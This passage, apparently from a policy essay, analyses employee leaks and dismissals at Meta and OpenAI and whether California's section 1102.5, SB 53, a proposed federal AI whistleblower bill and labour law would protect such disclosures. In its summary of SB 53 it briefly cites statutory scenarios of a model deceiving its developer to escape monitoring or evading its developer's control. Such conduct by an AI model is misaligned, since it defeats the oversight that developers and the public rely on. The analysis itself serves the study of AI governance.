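The table compares a blanket ban on leaks with two alternatives. One allows leaks made with a good motive, and the other allows leaks that reveal a serious danger.

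| Employee | Blanket rule | Rule based on motive | Rule based on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, for money | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ben, out of annoyance | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Carla, to expose the danger | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

Meta would be right that the harm to the company is the same in all three cases. But the benefit to the public is also the same, because parents learn about the chatbot whoever sent the recording. These leaks are valuable because of what the recording contains, so the main fault of a blanket rule is that it ignores the danger, though ignoring motive is a lesser fault.

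Motive still affects how much the company can trust each employee afterwards. Anna might sell the next recording too, even if it contained only a product plan. Carla would probably leak again only if she found another danger. An employer could reasonably forbid all selling of information and treat Carla more leniently than Ben.

If Carla had misunderstood the meeting, and the executives were describing a fault that engineers had already fixed, her motive would be just as good, but the leak would harm the company without protecting anyone. Whether she deserved dismissal would depend on how reasonable her mistake was and whether she could have checked. If the recording also contained an hour of unrelated product plans, she should have sent only the relevant part, however good her motive.

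Meta could reply that Carla should have used an internal channel. Under its code, employees can take concerns to a manager, the legal department, internal audit or a reporting system called SpeakUp, which often allows anonymous reports. This reply is good when the people receiving the report do not yet know about the danger or can overrule those who accepted it, but much weaker when senior staff have already approved what worries her.

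In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's AI chatbots could say. The document allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a reprint of the Reuters story. An employee who objected through the legal department would have been complaining to a department that had approved them.

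Reuters did not identify its source or describe the source's motive. Under a blanket rule, an employee who supplied the document would have committed the same offence as one who leaked a product launch. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found it understandable that the document was confidential, but wrote that documents like it are among the best descriptions of how AI systems can be expected to behave.

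### Whether leaks make a company less likely to change

Bosworth told employees in February 2025 that leaking was also bad tactics. He said people think a leak will pressure Meta to change something, but "the opposite is more likely" because Meta has always played "the repeat game".

In what game theory calls a repeated game, the same players meet again and again, so each has to consider how a choice today will affect the others' behaviour later. If Meta changes a policy after a leak, employees learn that leaking works and do it more often. The company may therefore be better off refusing to change the policy, even when the leakers are right about it, much as a government may refuse to pay ransoms in order to discourage further kidnappings.

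According to a fuller transcript in Digitpatrox's *Meta CTO says the company is working to ‘catch’ leakers*, Bosworth also thought something should change and probably would "at some point". The quotation has a gap just before this, so it is unclear whether he meant the incentives or a policy that employees disliked.

The argument is logically sound, but it depends on how much refusing costs. Suppose, to use invented figures, that dropping an unpopular policy after a leak would save Meta $10 million in bad publicity but encourage five more leaks costing $3 million each. Meta would lose $15 million to save $10 million, so it should refuse. If keeping the policy would instead cost $100 million in fines and lost advertising, it should give in. Leaks can raise the cost of refusing by bringing in regulators, politicians and customers, who have no reason to care whether giving in encourages Meta's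 employees to leak.

The chatbot rules are the clearest case against Bosworth's claim. Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesperson Andy Stone called them erroneous and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged.

Two US senators criticised the timing of Meta's changes. Senator Hawley's office (2025) published a letter saying that Meta had made retractions "only after this alarming content came to light". A letter from Senator Markey's office said that Meta had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public. Meta actually made the changes after receiving Reuters' questions but before the story came out, which suggests that the prospect of publicity was enough to prompt them.

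According to one of the documents about fraudulent advertising, from November 2024, Meta's leadership had decided to act on such advertising only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. After the Reuters stories, two senators urged federal regulators to investigate, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta. If the document was accurate, leaks could change Meta's behaviour by creating regulatory pressure.

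Other cases fit Bosworth's claim better. After the January 2025 meeting leaked, he treated the leak as proof that Meta had been right to restrict questions. In April 2026 the press learned of a plan to lay off about 10% of the staff, almost 8,000 people. Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told employees that the company was announcing the cuts early because details had leaked, Fortune (2026) reported. She wrote that Meta would normally have settled more details first, according to *Meta cuts 10% of staff* (Pash, 2026). The leak apparently did not change the decision to make the cuts.

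Bosworth is therefore probably right about leaks of ordinary business decisions, which a company can defend in public even if employees dislike them, but probably wrong about leaks of something it cannot defend. These are only a few cases, and outsiders would seldom hear about a change that Meta abandoned because someone leaked the discussion. Bosworth also had a reason to make the claim whether or not it was true, since employees who think leaking is useless are less likely to try it.

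If Meta repeatedly ignores employees' internal complaints, they have more reason to go to the press. At the same session, an employee asked Bosworth about Zuckerberg's remark that companies needed more "masculine energy". Bosworth told her in front of her colleagues that asking without having listened to the interview was "not acceptable". He was right that she had misquoted the remark, but a public rebuke is a poor way to persuade people to raise complaints inside the company.

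### How the dismissals became public

Meta announced its dismissals itself. It gave a statement to The Verge and emailed the same one to Quartz, which predicted more dismissals. The announcement was evidently a warning, since a dismissal can deter other employees only if they hear about it. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2024 dismissals first became known through one unnamed source, and OpenAI did not publicly explain them at the time.

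Meta was fairer to the people it dismissed in one respect, because it did not name them. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov faced a published accusation of leaking that their employer had neither confirmed nor explained. But anonymity also means that nobody can ask the 20 people Meta dismissed for their side.

Meta's announcement also gives less detail about the alleged leaks than Aschenbrenner's interview does. He described the document he had shared, its recipients and the line that OpenAI objected to, so outsiders can debate whether it was a leak. Meta gave only the number of employees it dismissed and its policy. The words "no matter the intent" may mainly show what Meta wanted its remaining employees to believe, since a company that wants to discourage leaks has good reason to make its rule sound absolute, even if it is more lenient in practice.

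## Whether whistleblower law would have protected these employees

A company cannot enforce a confidentiality rule against a report that the law protects, even if the rule is as broad as Meta's. But the United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes federal laws that each cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and state laws that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who warns about a real danger can therefore be unprotected because they told the wrong person or because the danger is legal.

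Aschenbrenner sent his security memo to board members and shared the preparedness document with outside researchers. Meta employees passed internal information to people outside the company, apparently including reporters. California law at the time probably protected none of these disclosures. The security memo came closest to qualifying for protection, and a similar memo would be more likely to qualify today.

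### The security memo under section 1102.5

The main law that applied to Aschenbrenner was section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which forbids employers from retaliating against employees for reporting suspected violations of the law. It covers almost every employee in the state, whether or not reporting problems is part of their job, so he could easily have shown that it covered him.

The board members were probably acceptable recipients of a report. When California passed the law in 1984, it protected only reports to the government. In 2013 the legislature added reports to "a person with authority over the employee" and to colleagues who can investigate, discover or correct the violation, as Justice Liu explained for the California Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023).

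OpenAI could object that a director acting alone had no power to give Aschenbrenner orders, and that outside directors were not his colleagues. But the board as a whole had authority over management, and California courts interpret the Labor Code generously in favour of employees. The objection would be even weaker if Sutskever was one of the recipients, because he also co-led Aschenbrenner's team.

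The harder requirement is "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. In court, Aschenbrenner would have to name a law that he could reasonably have believed OpenAI was breaking, though he would not have had to cite it in the memo or be right about the breach.

No US law in 2023 specified how well AI companies had to protect their model weights. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report how they protected the weights, but it set no minimum standard. California requires businesses to take reasonable care of certain personal information, but the memo Aschenbrenner described was about weights and algorithmic secrets. A company that guards its own secrets badly may lose the legal right to stop others from using them, but it does not usually break the law.

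Delaware's rule that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee serious risks probably would not help him either, because judges developed that duty and section 1102.5 refers to statutes, rules and regulations.

He would have had a better case if the memo had shown that OpenAI was misleading investors about its security or leaving customers' personal data exposed. Nothing public suggests that the memo did. By his account to Patel, he made serious criticisms of OpenAI's security but did not accuse the company of breaking the law.

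### Whether it matters that the board already knew

OpenAI says it told the board about the early 2023 breach before Aschenbrenner joined. If that breach prompted his memo, the company might argue that he told the directors nothing new and therefore made no "disclosure". The California Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Kolla's*.

In April 2014 a bartender complained to the owner of an Orange County nightclub that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The state's Labor Commissioner sued, but an appeals court held that the bartender had disclosed nothing because the owner must already have known about the unpaid wages.

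The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in May 2023. Liu noted that section 1102.5 protects reports to people who can investigate or correct a violation, not just to people who might discover it. The owner could have corrected this violation by paying her. The appeals court's rule would also have discouraged employees from backing up a colleague's complaint, even though several complaints are harder for a company to ignore than one.

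OpenAI therefore could not defeat a claim just by showing that the directors knew about the breach. In his memo, Aschenbrenner also argued that the company's security was still poor, which the directors might not have known even if they knew about the breach.

But part of *Kolla's* would hurt him. The nightclub had not taken part in the case, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue against A.C.R.'s side, who warned that a broad definition of disclosure would turn everyday disputes at work into whistleblower cases. Liu replied that the employee must still reasonably believe that someone broke the law, which excludes disagreements over "discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics".

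Failing to pay wages is plainly illegal, but how much a company spends on security is usually up to the company. Unless Aschenbrenner could point to a law that OpenAI was breaking, a court would probably treat the memo as a disagreement over policy. OpenAI could then have punished him for sending it without violating section 1102.5, even if the punishment was unfair.

### Outside researchers and reporters under section 1102.5

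Section 1102.5 would not have protected Aschenbrenner for sending the preparedness document to three outside researchers. None of them is known to have been a government official, and they were neither his managers nor his colleagues, so sending it to them would not have been protected even if it had accused OpenAI of a crime. He also described the document as brainstorming about how to prepare for AGI, not as a report that OpenAI had broken a law.

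Reporters are not on the list of recipients either. A Meta employee in California could be protected for sending evidence of fraud to a regulator, but not for sending it to The Verge. Employees in other states would have to rely on their own states' laws, and Meta has not said where the roughly 20 people it dismissed worked.

Meta is publicly traded, so the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects its employees when they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Boeing fired two auditors after they talked to a Seattle newspaper. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Act did not protect them, because the media were not among the recipients Congress had listed.

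This limit is defensible because a regulator can keep a trade secret confidential while it investigates, but a newspaper may publish it. The limit is much harder to defend when the conduct is dangerous but legal, since a regulator may have no power to stop it and publicity may be the only way to put pressure on the company.

Section 1102.5 bars employers from adopting or enforcing a policy that prevents employees from making protected reports, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*. Read literally, a ban on sharing any internal information outside the company would cover evidence sent to a regulator, and Meta could not lawfully enforce it in that case.

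According to Work Lawyers' guide to the section, it does not override genuine trade-secret protections. However, a 2016 federal law gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation.

### Who can report what under SB 53

California has since passed SB 53, a law aimed at companies like OpenAI. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The law does not apply to dismissals in 2024 or 2025, but it shows how the same conduct would be treated now.

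The new protections are for a "covered employee", which the statute defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Such incidents include theft of model weights that leads to death, injury or loss of property, and loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

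Aschenbrenner could argue that he would be covered, because the superalignment team was trying to keep very capable systems under control. OpenAI could reply that he researched future systems and was not responsible for managing the risks of existing ones. The definition could support either side, and no court is known to have settled the question. Someone on OpenAI's security team would have a clearer claim to protection for the same memo.

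A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

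- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers the "storage" of models, so it could include weak security. But the theft of a model would not be enough by itself, because a person copying the weights does not count as a model evading control. Aschenbrenner would have to show that the thief could foreseeably use the model for something like a biological weapon. That would have been difficult with OpenAI's models in 2023 and would be easier with current ones, though he would still need to describe a specific danger rather than a general risk that someone might misuse powerful technology.

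SB 53 applies this catastrophic threshold only to reports of danger, although Sayidali and colleagues describe it as applying to all safety disclosures. A covered employee may also report that the company has broken the statute's transparency rules, however small the danger. The second kind of report is the more promising option for a memo about security.

### Whether the security memo would now qualify

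SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The company may not make materially misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

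If OpenAI's framework said that only a small group of employees could copy its model weights, and a researcher discovered that hundreds could, a memo reporting this would give reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law. The memo would probably not qualify for protection if the framework promised very little, or if the researcher only thought that the promised measures were too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service. A memo solely about stolen training methods would probably not qualify either, because this part of the statute concerns weights.

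Aschenbrenner might not need to be a covered employee to be protected. Under SB 53, section 1102.5 remains in place, and staff who are not covered employees may use it to report violations of the new rules. SB 53 may therefore affect his case most by making some poor security illegal, which makes the older, broader protection of section 1102.5 available.

SB 53 also protects a report only if the employee makes it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to look into the problem or put it right. Directors probably count as people with authority over the employee, for the same reasons as under section 1102.5.

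Employees also have a safer way to reach the board than Aschenbrenner had. A large developer must let covered employees report such concerns anonymously and must send them monthly updates on its investigation. At least every three months, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. This requirement would make it hard for a company to argue that directors should not hear about such a concern.

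SB 53 would still not protect Aschenbrenner for sharing the preparedness document, because outside researchers are not on the law's list of recipients and he was not reporting a violation. The same gap could affect Korbak, because OpenAI held his contacts with METR against him in 2026 and METR is not a government authority. Reporters are not on the list either, so the law would not protect a Meta employee who leaked to the press, even about a catastrophic risk.

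Congress could still override SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. No such law is known to have passed, and it would be less likely to override section 1102.5, a general employment law, than SB 53.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

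Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee that day. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, records no later action on it.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither the original whistleblower bill nor the amendment is known to have become law.

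The proposed federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* fits the security memo much better than California's laws do. The U.S. Senate bill would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", defined as "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the lapse existed, and would not have to show that it was illegal or could kill anyone.

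The bill would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that a similar standard has covered federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. Many warnings about AI that fall short of SB 53's threshold could therefore be protected.

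The bill would probably also cover Aschenbrenner's choice of recipients. It lists regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, as well as supervisors and anyone else "working for the employer" whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem. OpenAI might dispute whether an outside director works for the company, but a researcher could reasonably think directors had the power to act.

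If the bill applied to Aschenbrenner and he won, he could get his job back with twice his lost pay, plus compensation for other losses and legal costs. An employment contract could not force him to take the dispute to private arbitration first. But the bill has no provision for earlier dismissals, and US courts presume that a new law does not create liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. The bill would probably help a future employee who wrote such a memo, but not Aschenbrenner.

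The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect employees who shared the preparedness document with outside researchers or leaked to the press, because it does not cover disclosures to researchers or reporters. An employee who took Meta's rules for chatbot conversations with children to a senator would be protected if he reasonably believed that the rules posed a substantial and specific danger. That would be a significant improvement on section 1102.5, which would require him to identify a law that Meta seemed to be breaking.

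### Section 7 and conversations with reporters

The federal law most likely to protect a conversation with a reporter is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which is a labor law rather than a whistleblower law. Section 7 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. This right covers pay, layoffs and other working conditions, and it allows employees to seek public support by talking to the press. The Act excludes supervisors, so managers at Meta would generally not have this right.

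Some of what leaked from Meta concerned working conditions, such as the layoffs that Zuckerberg discussed in January 2025. If several employees had agreed to tell a reporter about the layoffs in order to press for better severance pay, section 7 would probably have protected them.

One employee acting alone would have a weaker case, unless he was speaking for colleagues or trying to persuade them to act together. Someone who leaked a recording out of curiosity, or to embarrass Zuckerberg, probably would not be protected. Unannounced product plans, which also leaked, are not working conditions. A recording that covered both working conditions and product plans would be harder to classify, because Meta could say it dismissed the employee only for revealing the plans.

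Section 7 protects employees' shared interests at work, not the public's interest in safe products. It could protect a group that told reporters about layoffs but not an employee who exposed a chatbot dangerous to children. It would also do little for Aschenbrenner, since neither theft of OpenAI's models nor planning for AGI was a working condition in the ordinary sense.

### How far section 7 limits Meta's rule

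Employers may not keep rules that interfere with rights under section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, even if they have never punished anyone for breaking them. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, set its current test for such rules in the 2023 *Stericycle* case. The decision overruled a more employer-friendly standard from 2017, according to the NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules*.

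Under the test, the board's general counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, must first show that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights. If so, the board presumes that the rule is unlawful, according to the law firm Benesch. The employer can then defend the rule by proving that it serves a legitimate and substantial business interest, and that a narrower rule would not serve that interest.

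A ban on sharing "internal" information, whatever the employee's intent, would probably fail this test if Meta applied it literally. An employee could reasonably think that it forbade telling a union organiser or a reporter about pay and layoffs. Meta has a strong interest in protecting source code and product plans, but it could do so with a rule that names them specifically. But the public knows the policy mainly from Arnold's brief description, and the full text may contain an exception for discussing working conditions.

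*Stericycle* may not last. Smith (2026), in *NLRB's Strict Decision on Work Rules Remains in Place*, wrote in April that the board seemed likely to overturn it but had not done so. SHRM reported that the general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked the board to overturn it in a case against Honeywell. The Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August, which matters because the board by tradition overturns a precedent only when at least three members vote to do so. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the board would begin reconsidering many decisions from the Biden years.

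The NLRB's new majority began overturning precedents in September, starting with one that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. *Stericycle* is not known to have been overturned since.

Even the 2017 standard limited what Meta could forbid. Under that standard, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) generally treated bans on discussing pay or working conditions as unlawful, though it accepted many rules protecting confidential business information. In April 2026 a unanimous board also found that Prime Communications, a Texas company, had broken the law with overly broad confidentiality terms in its severance agreements, according to an NLRB case summary (2026). The board judges severance agreements separately from workplace rules, but the vote suggests that some limits on confidentiality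 have support from members of both parties.

An unlawful rule would not automatically make the Meta dismissals unlawful. The board can order a company to withdraw a rule that is too broad, but it generally overturns a dismissal under that rule only if the employee's conduct related to section 7 rights. Someone who sold product plans to a competitor could not get their job back just because the policy also banned talking about pay.

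### The acts and the laws compared

The table applies section 1102.5 as it stood when each act took place and treats SB 53 and the federal bill as if they had been in force. A question mark means a court or the labour board could reasonably decide the other way.

| Act | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Federal bill | Section 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the security memo to board members | Probably not protected (?): no law clearly required better security | Protected if it showed a breach of the published framework and he was a covered employee (?) | Probably protected (?): it described a security lapse, but outside directors may not count as recipients | Not protected: it did not concern working conditions |
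| Sharing the preparedness document with outside researchers | Not protected: unlisted recipients and no reported violation | Not protected: same reasons | Not protected: unlisted recipients | Not protected: it did not concern working conditions |
| Passing Meta's internal information to the press | Not protected: reporters are not listed | Not protected: same reason | Not protected: same reason | Protected if employees acted together over working conditions (?); not protected for product plans |

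### Whether anyone has brought a claim

Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and the roughly 20 people Meta fired are not known to have brought claims over their dismissals. The labour board accepts charges only within six months, so the deadline for a section 7 case over Meta's February 2025 dismissals passed around August 2025. Anyone Meta dismissed in California that month would generally have until about February 2028 to sue for damages under section 1102.5.

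The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the employees had no good claims. Some may have settled privately or gone to arbitration, which is usually confidential. Others may have decided that a lawsuit would cost too much or make it harder to find another job. Aschenbrenner would also have had to base his case on a memo that probably did not report anything illegal.

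## What the dismissals signal to employees who disagree

A company that dismisses someone for leaking usually hopes to deter other leaks. The dismissal may also have a chilling effect, in which employees hold back speech that the company's rules permit, such as objecting in a meeting or warning the board, because they fear punishment.

Meta clearly wanted to deter leaks. But dismissals can have a chilling effect even if the employer doesn't want one and everyone it dismissed did leak, because employees act on what they believe about a case.

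### How punishing leaks can silence permitted speech

Employees seldom see the evidence against a dismissed colleague. OpenAI told its staff that Aschenbrenner had leaked information. By his account, the company identified the document only after he and others pressed for an answer. Until then, cautious colleagues had to guess what the offence was, and their safest course was to avoid anything that might resemble it.

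In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the US Supreme Court considered a California requirement that veterans declare they did not advocate overthrowing the government in order to receive a tax exemption. Justice William Brennan wrote that a man who has to prove his own speech lawful will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". The constitutional right to free speech does not bind private employers, but the reasoning applies to their staff too, because an at-will employee accused of leaking may have to persuade the company's own investigators that he did nothing wrong.

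OpenAI employees might stop sending drafts to outside experts, even drafts that contain no secrets, and lose criticism that would have improved their work. They might also stop writing to the board, which would then hear about problems mainly from managers.

How much employees hold back depends on whose account they believe. Those who trust OpenAI's explanation of Aschenbrenner's dismissal would conclude only that they need to check documents carefully before sharing them outside the company, while those who trust Aschenbrenner would also conclude that a memo to directors can get its author fired months later.

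People who publicise what they see as retaliation can spread the fear they object to. Forlini reported that after OpenAI dismissed Wang in October 2026, Wang said the message to remaining employees was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". If OpenAI's account of her case is right, her warning could frighten colleagues who are not at risk.

Employees can learn less from Izmailov's case because nobody has said publicly what he allegedly leaked. The lesson at Meta was mostly not to talk to outsiders, and nothing public suggests that the company punished anyone for disagreeing internally.

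Fear of dismissal could even increase leaks, because a memo to the board names its author and a tip to a reporter usually doesn't. If an employee thinks she has a 10% chance of being fired for the memo and only a 2% chance for the tip, she has a reason to choose the reporter.

### How likely dismissal is

An ordinary Meta employee had a tiny risk of being dismissed for leaking. An OpenAI employee's view of that risk after the April 2024 dismissals would depend heavily on which group she compared herself with.

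| Group | People | Reported dismissals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's staff, end of 2024 | 74,067 | About 20 | 1 in 3,700 |
| OpenAI's staff, November 2023 | About 770 | 2 | 1 in 385 |
| Authors of the superalignment team's December 2023 paper | 12 | 2 | 1 in 6 |

The one-in-six figure overstates the risk of dismissal, because almost any small group looks risky if someone picks it after learning who lost their jobs. The OpenAI figures also rely on a single unnamed source for Izmailov's dismissal. Still, a researcher on the superalignment team would naturally have thought about her colleagues.

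The risk of being caught leaking depends on how many people leaked, so none of these shares measures it. If 200 Meta employees had leaked, dismissing 20 of them would mean a 10% risk for each leaker. With 2,000 leakers, the risk would be 1%. Employees trying to work out the risk of raising a concern would need to know how many colleagues had raised one and how many of those later lost their jobs. Neither company has published such figures.

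### What an employee stands to lose

Suppose an employee would lose $1 million in shares if her company dismissed her. She has found a security weakness and is thinking of sending the board a memo about it. If she puts the chance of dismissal at 1%, her expected loss is $10,000. Then the company fires a colleague who wrote a similar memo, and she raises her estimate to 10%. Her expected loss is now $100,000, although the weakness is still just as serious.

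She would receive very little of the benefit. Suppose she owns one hundred-thousandth of a $100 billion company, a theft of its models would cost the company $1 billion, and her memo has a 1% chance of preventing the theft. The memo is then worth $10 million to the shareholders on average, of which her part is $100. The public might benefit too, but would not pay her for it.

On these invented figures, an employee who considered only her own interests would not write the memo, even at the lower risk. Employees who speak up do so mainly for other people's sake, and their decision depends on how much they are willing to lose. Someone willing to accept an expected loss of $50,000 would write the memo before her colleague's dismissal but not after it.

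The same weighing of risk deters someone from selling model designs, which is what the company wants. It becomes a problem when employees cannot distinguish selling designs from the memo, because they then see the memo as riskier too.

The $1 million may overstate what some employees stand to lose, because people normally keep the shares they have already earned, and AI researchers can often find another good job, as Izmailov did. Others could also lose their right to stay in the US. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled foreign workers, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or leave.

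### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI employees had a financial reason to stay quiet even after they left. According to a later summary in The Information, the company required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise it, to keep their vested equity. This equity was shares or similar rights they had already earned.

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. The agreement forbade criticism for life, and a former employee could break it just by saying it existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he resigned that spring, expecting to lose equity he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

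Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

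Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat may have kept former employees quiet, since a company doesn't need to carry out a threat against people who obey it. So the silence of those who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied with OpenAI's conduct. Whistleblowers later asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate the agreements.

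Aschenbrenner's case was different because the equity he gave up by refusing to sign, close to $1 million, had not yet vested, so the company had nothing to take back. He told Patel that it was "pretty rough" to make people sign to keep vested equity, but that a severance agreement might be different.

Offering a departing employee extra money for silence is less coercive than threatening to take away what he has earned, but the public may lose the same information either way. When Patel suggested that someone who had signed could not have given such an interview, Aschenbrenner answered "quite possibly not". If he had accepted the money, the HR warning might have remained almost unknown outside OpenAI.

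### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, the day Patel released the interview, AI company insiders published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy brief, reports that thirteen current and former employees signed it. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The signatories included Kokotajlo and Saunders. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

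The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, while the one current DeepMind employee, Neel Nanda, used his name. Five people are too few to compare the two companies properly, but the pattern is consistent with OpenAI's staff being more afraid than DeepMind's two months after the dismissals.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or take away vested equity because of such criticism.
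2. To provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Not to punish employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In May, OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand. In its reply, it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to the anonymous hotline it had announced in March.

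The fourth demand drew the strongest criticism. Achiam, the OpenAI employee who had spoken of "one red line", sympathised with the aim but argued that the proposal would in effect let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. He argued that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would have less influence over the decisions that worried them.

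Achiam's objection is strong where a company has a working process for handling complaints, because an employee who merely disagreed with the outcome could always decide that the process had failed. It is weaker where no process exists or where complaints go back to the managers responsible for the problem. The signatories also accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, but they did not settle the hardest question, which is who would decide whether the internal process had failed.

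Their demands would have helped Aschenbrenner with the security memo and the exit agreement, but might not have covered the preparedness document. He sent that document out for comments, and nothing suggests that he had first tried and failed to raise a concern inside OpenAI.

### Evidence that employees stay silent

The most striking figure comes from a weak source, a survey of people who work on AI by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. In it, 82% said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and more than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*).

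The equity answer fits the calculation above, but the 82% figure calls for caution. Someone who once let an inflated accuracy figure pass counts the same as someone who hid a serious danger. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Most importantly, the survey took place in 2026, and Movchan has no comparable figure from before April 2024, so nobody can tell whether the dismissals changed anything.

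Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist, interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chipmaking and research for a study described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). Many could name ethical risks and say which safeguards they wanted, but felt unable to act. Vlasceanu said they worked in places where "raising concerns costs you professionally".

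Interviewees also described tight deadlines, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed. These pressures would keep some engineers quiet even if no company had ever dismissed anyone for speaking up. Such interviews can identify reasons for silence but can't show how common each one is.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies. The interviews suggested that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting channels, according to *Call on AI Companies*. An employee may therefore stay silent because they do not know the channels exist, rather than out of fear. Better training would fix that, but it would not reassure employees who know about the channels and distrust them.

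AIWI and Coventry University have also designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them and which channels exist. The organisers screen out impostors with small questions about the industry that only insiders should be able to answer. No published results are known. Employees with a grievance may be more likely to take part, and the most frightened may not trust any survey, so the results would be hard to generalise to all staff.

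Beri and Baker (2026) assembled 30 cases of whistleblowing from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and recommended rewards, legal protection and anonymous reporting for a future AI programme. Because the dataset includes only people who spoke up, it can show what whistleblowers went through but not how many others saw something wrong and said nothing.

### Evidence that the cost of retaliation matters

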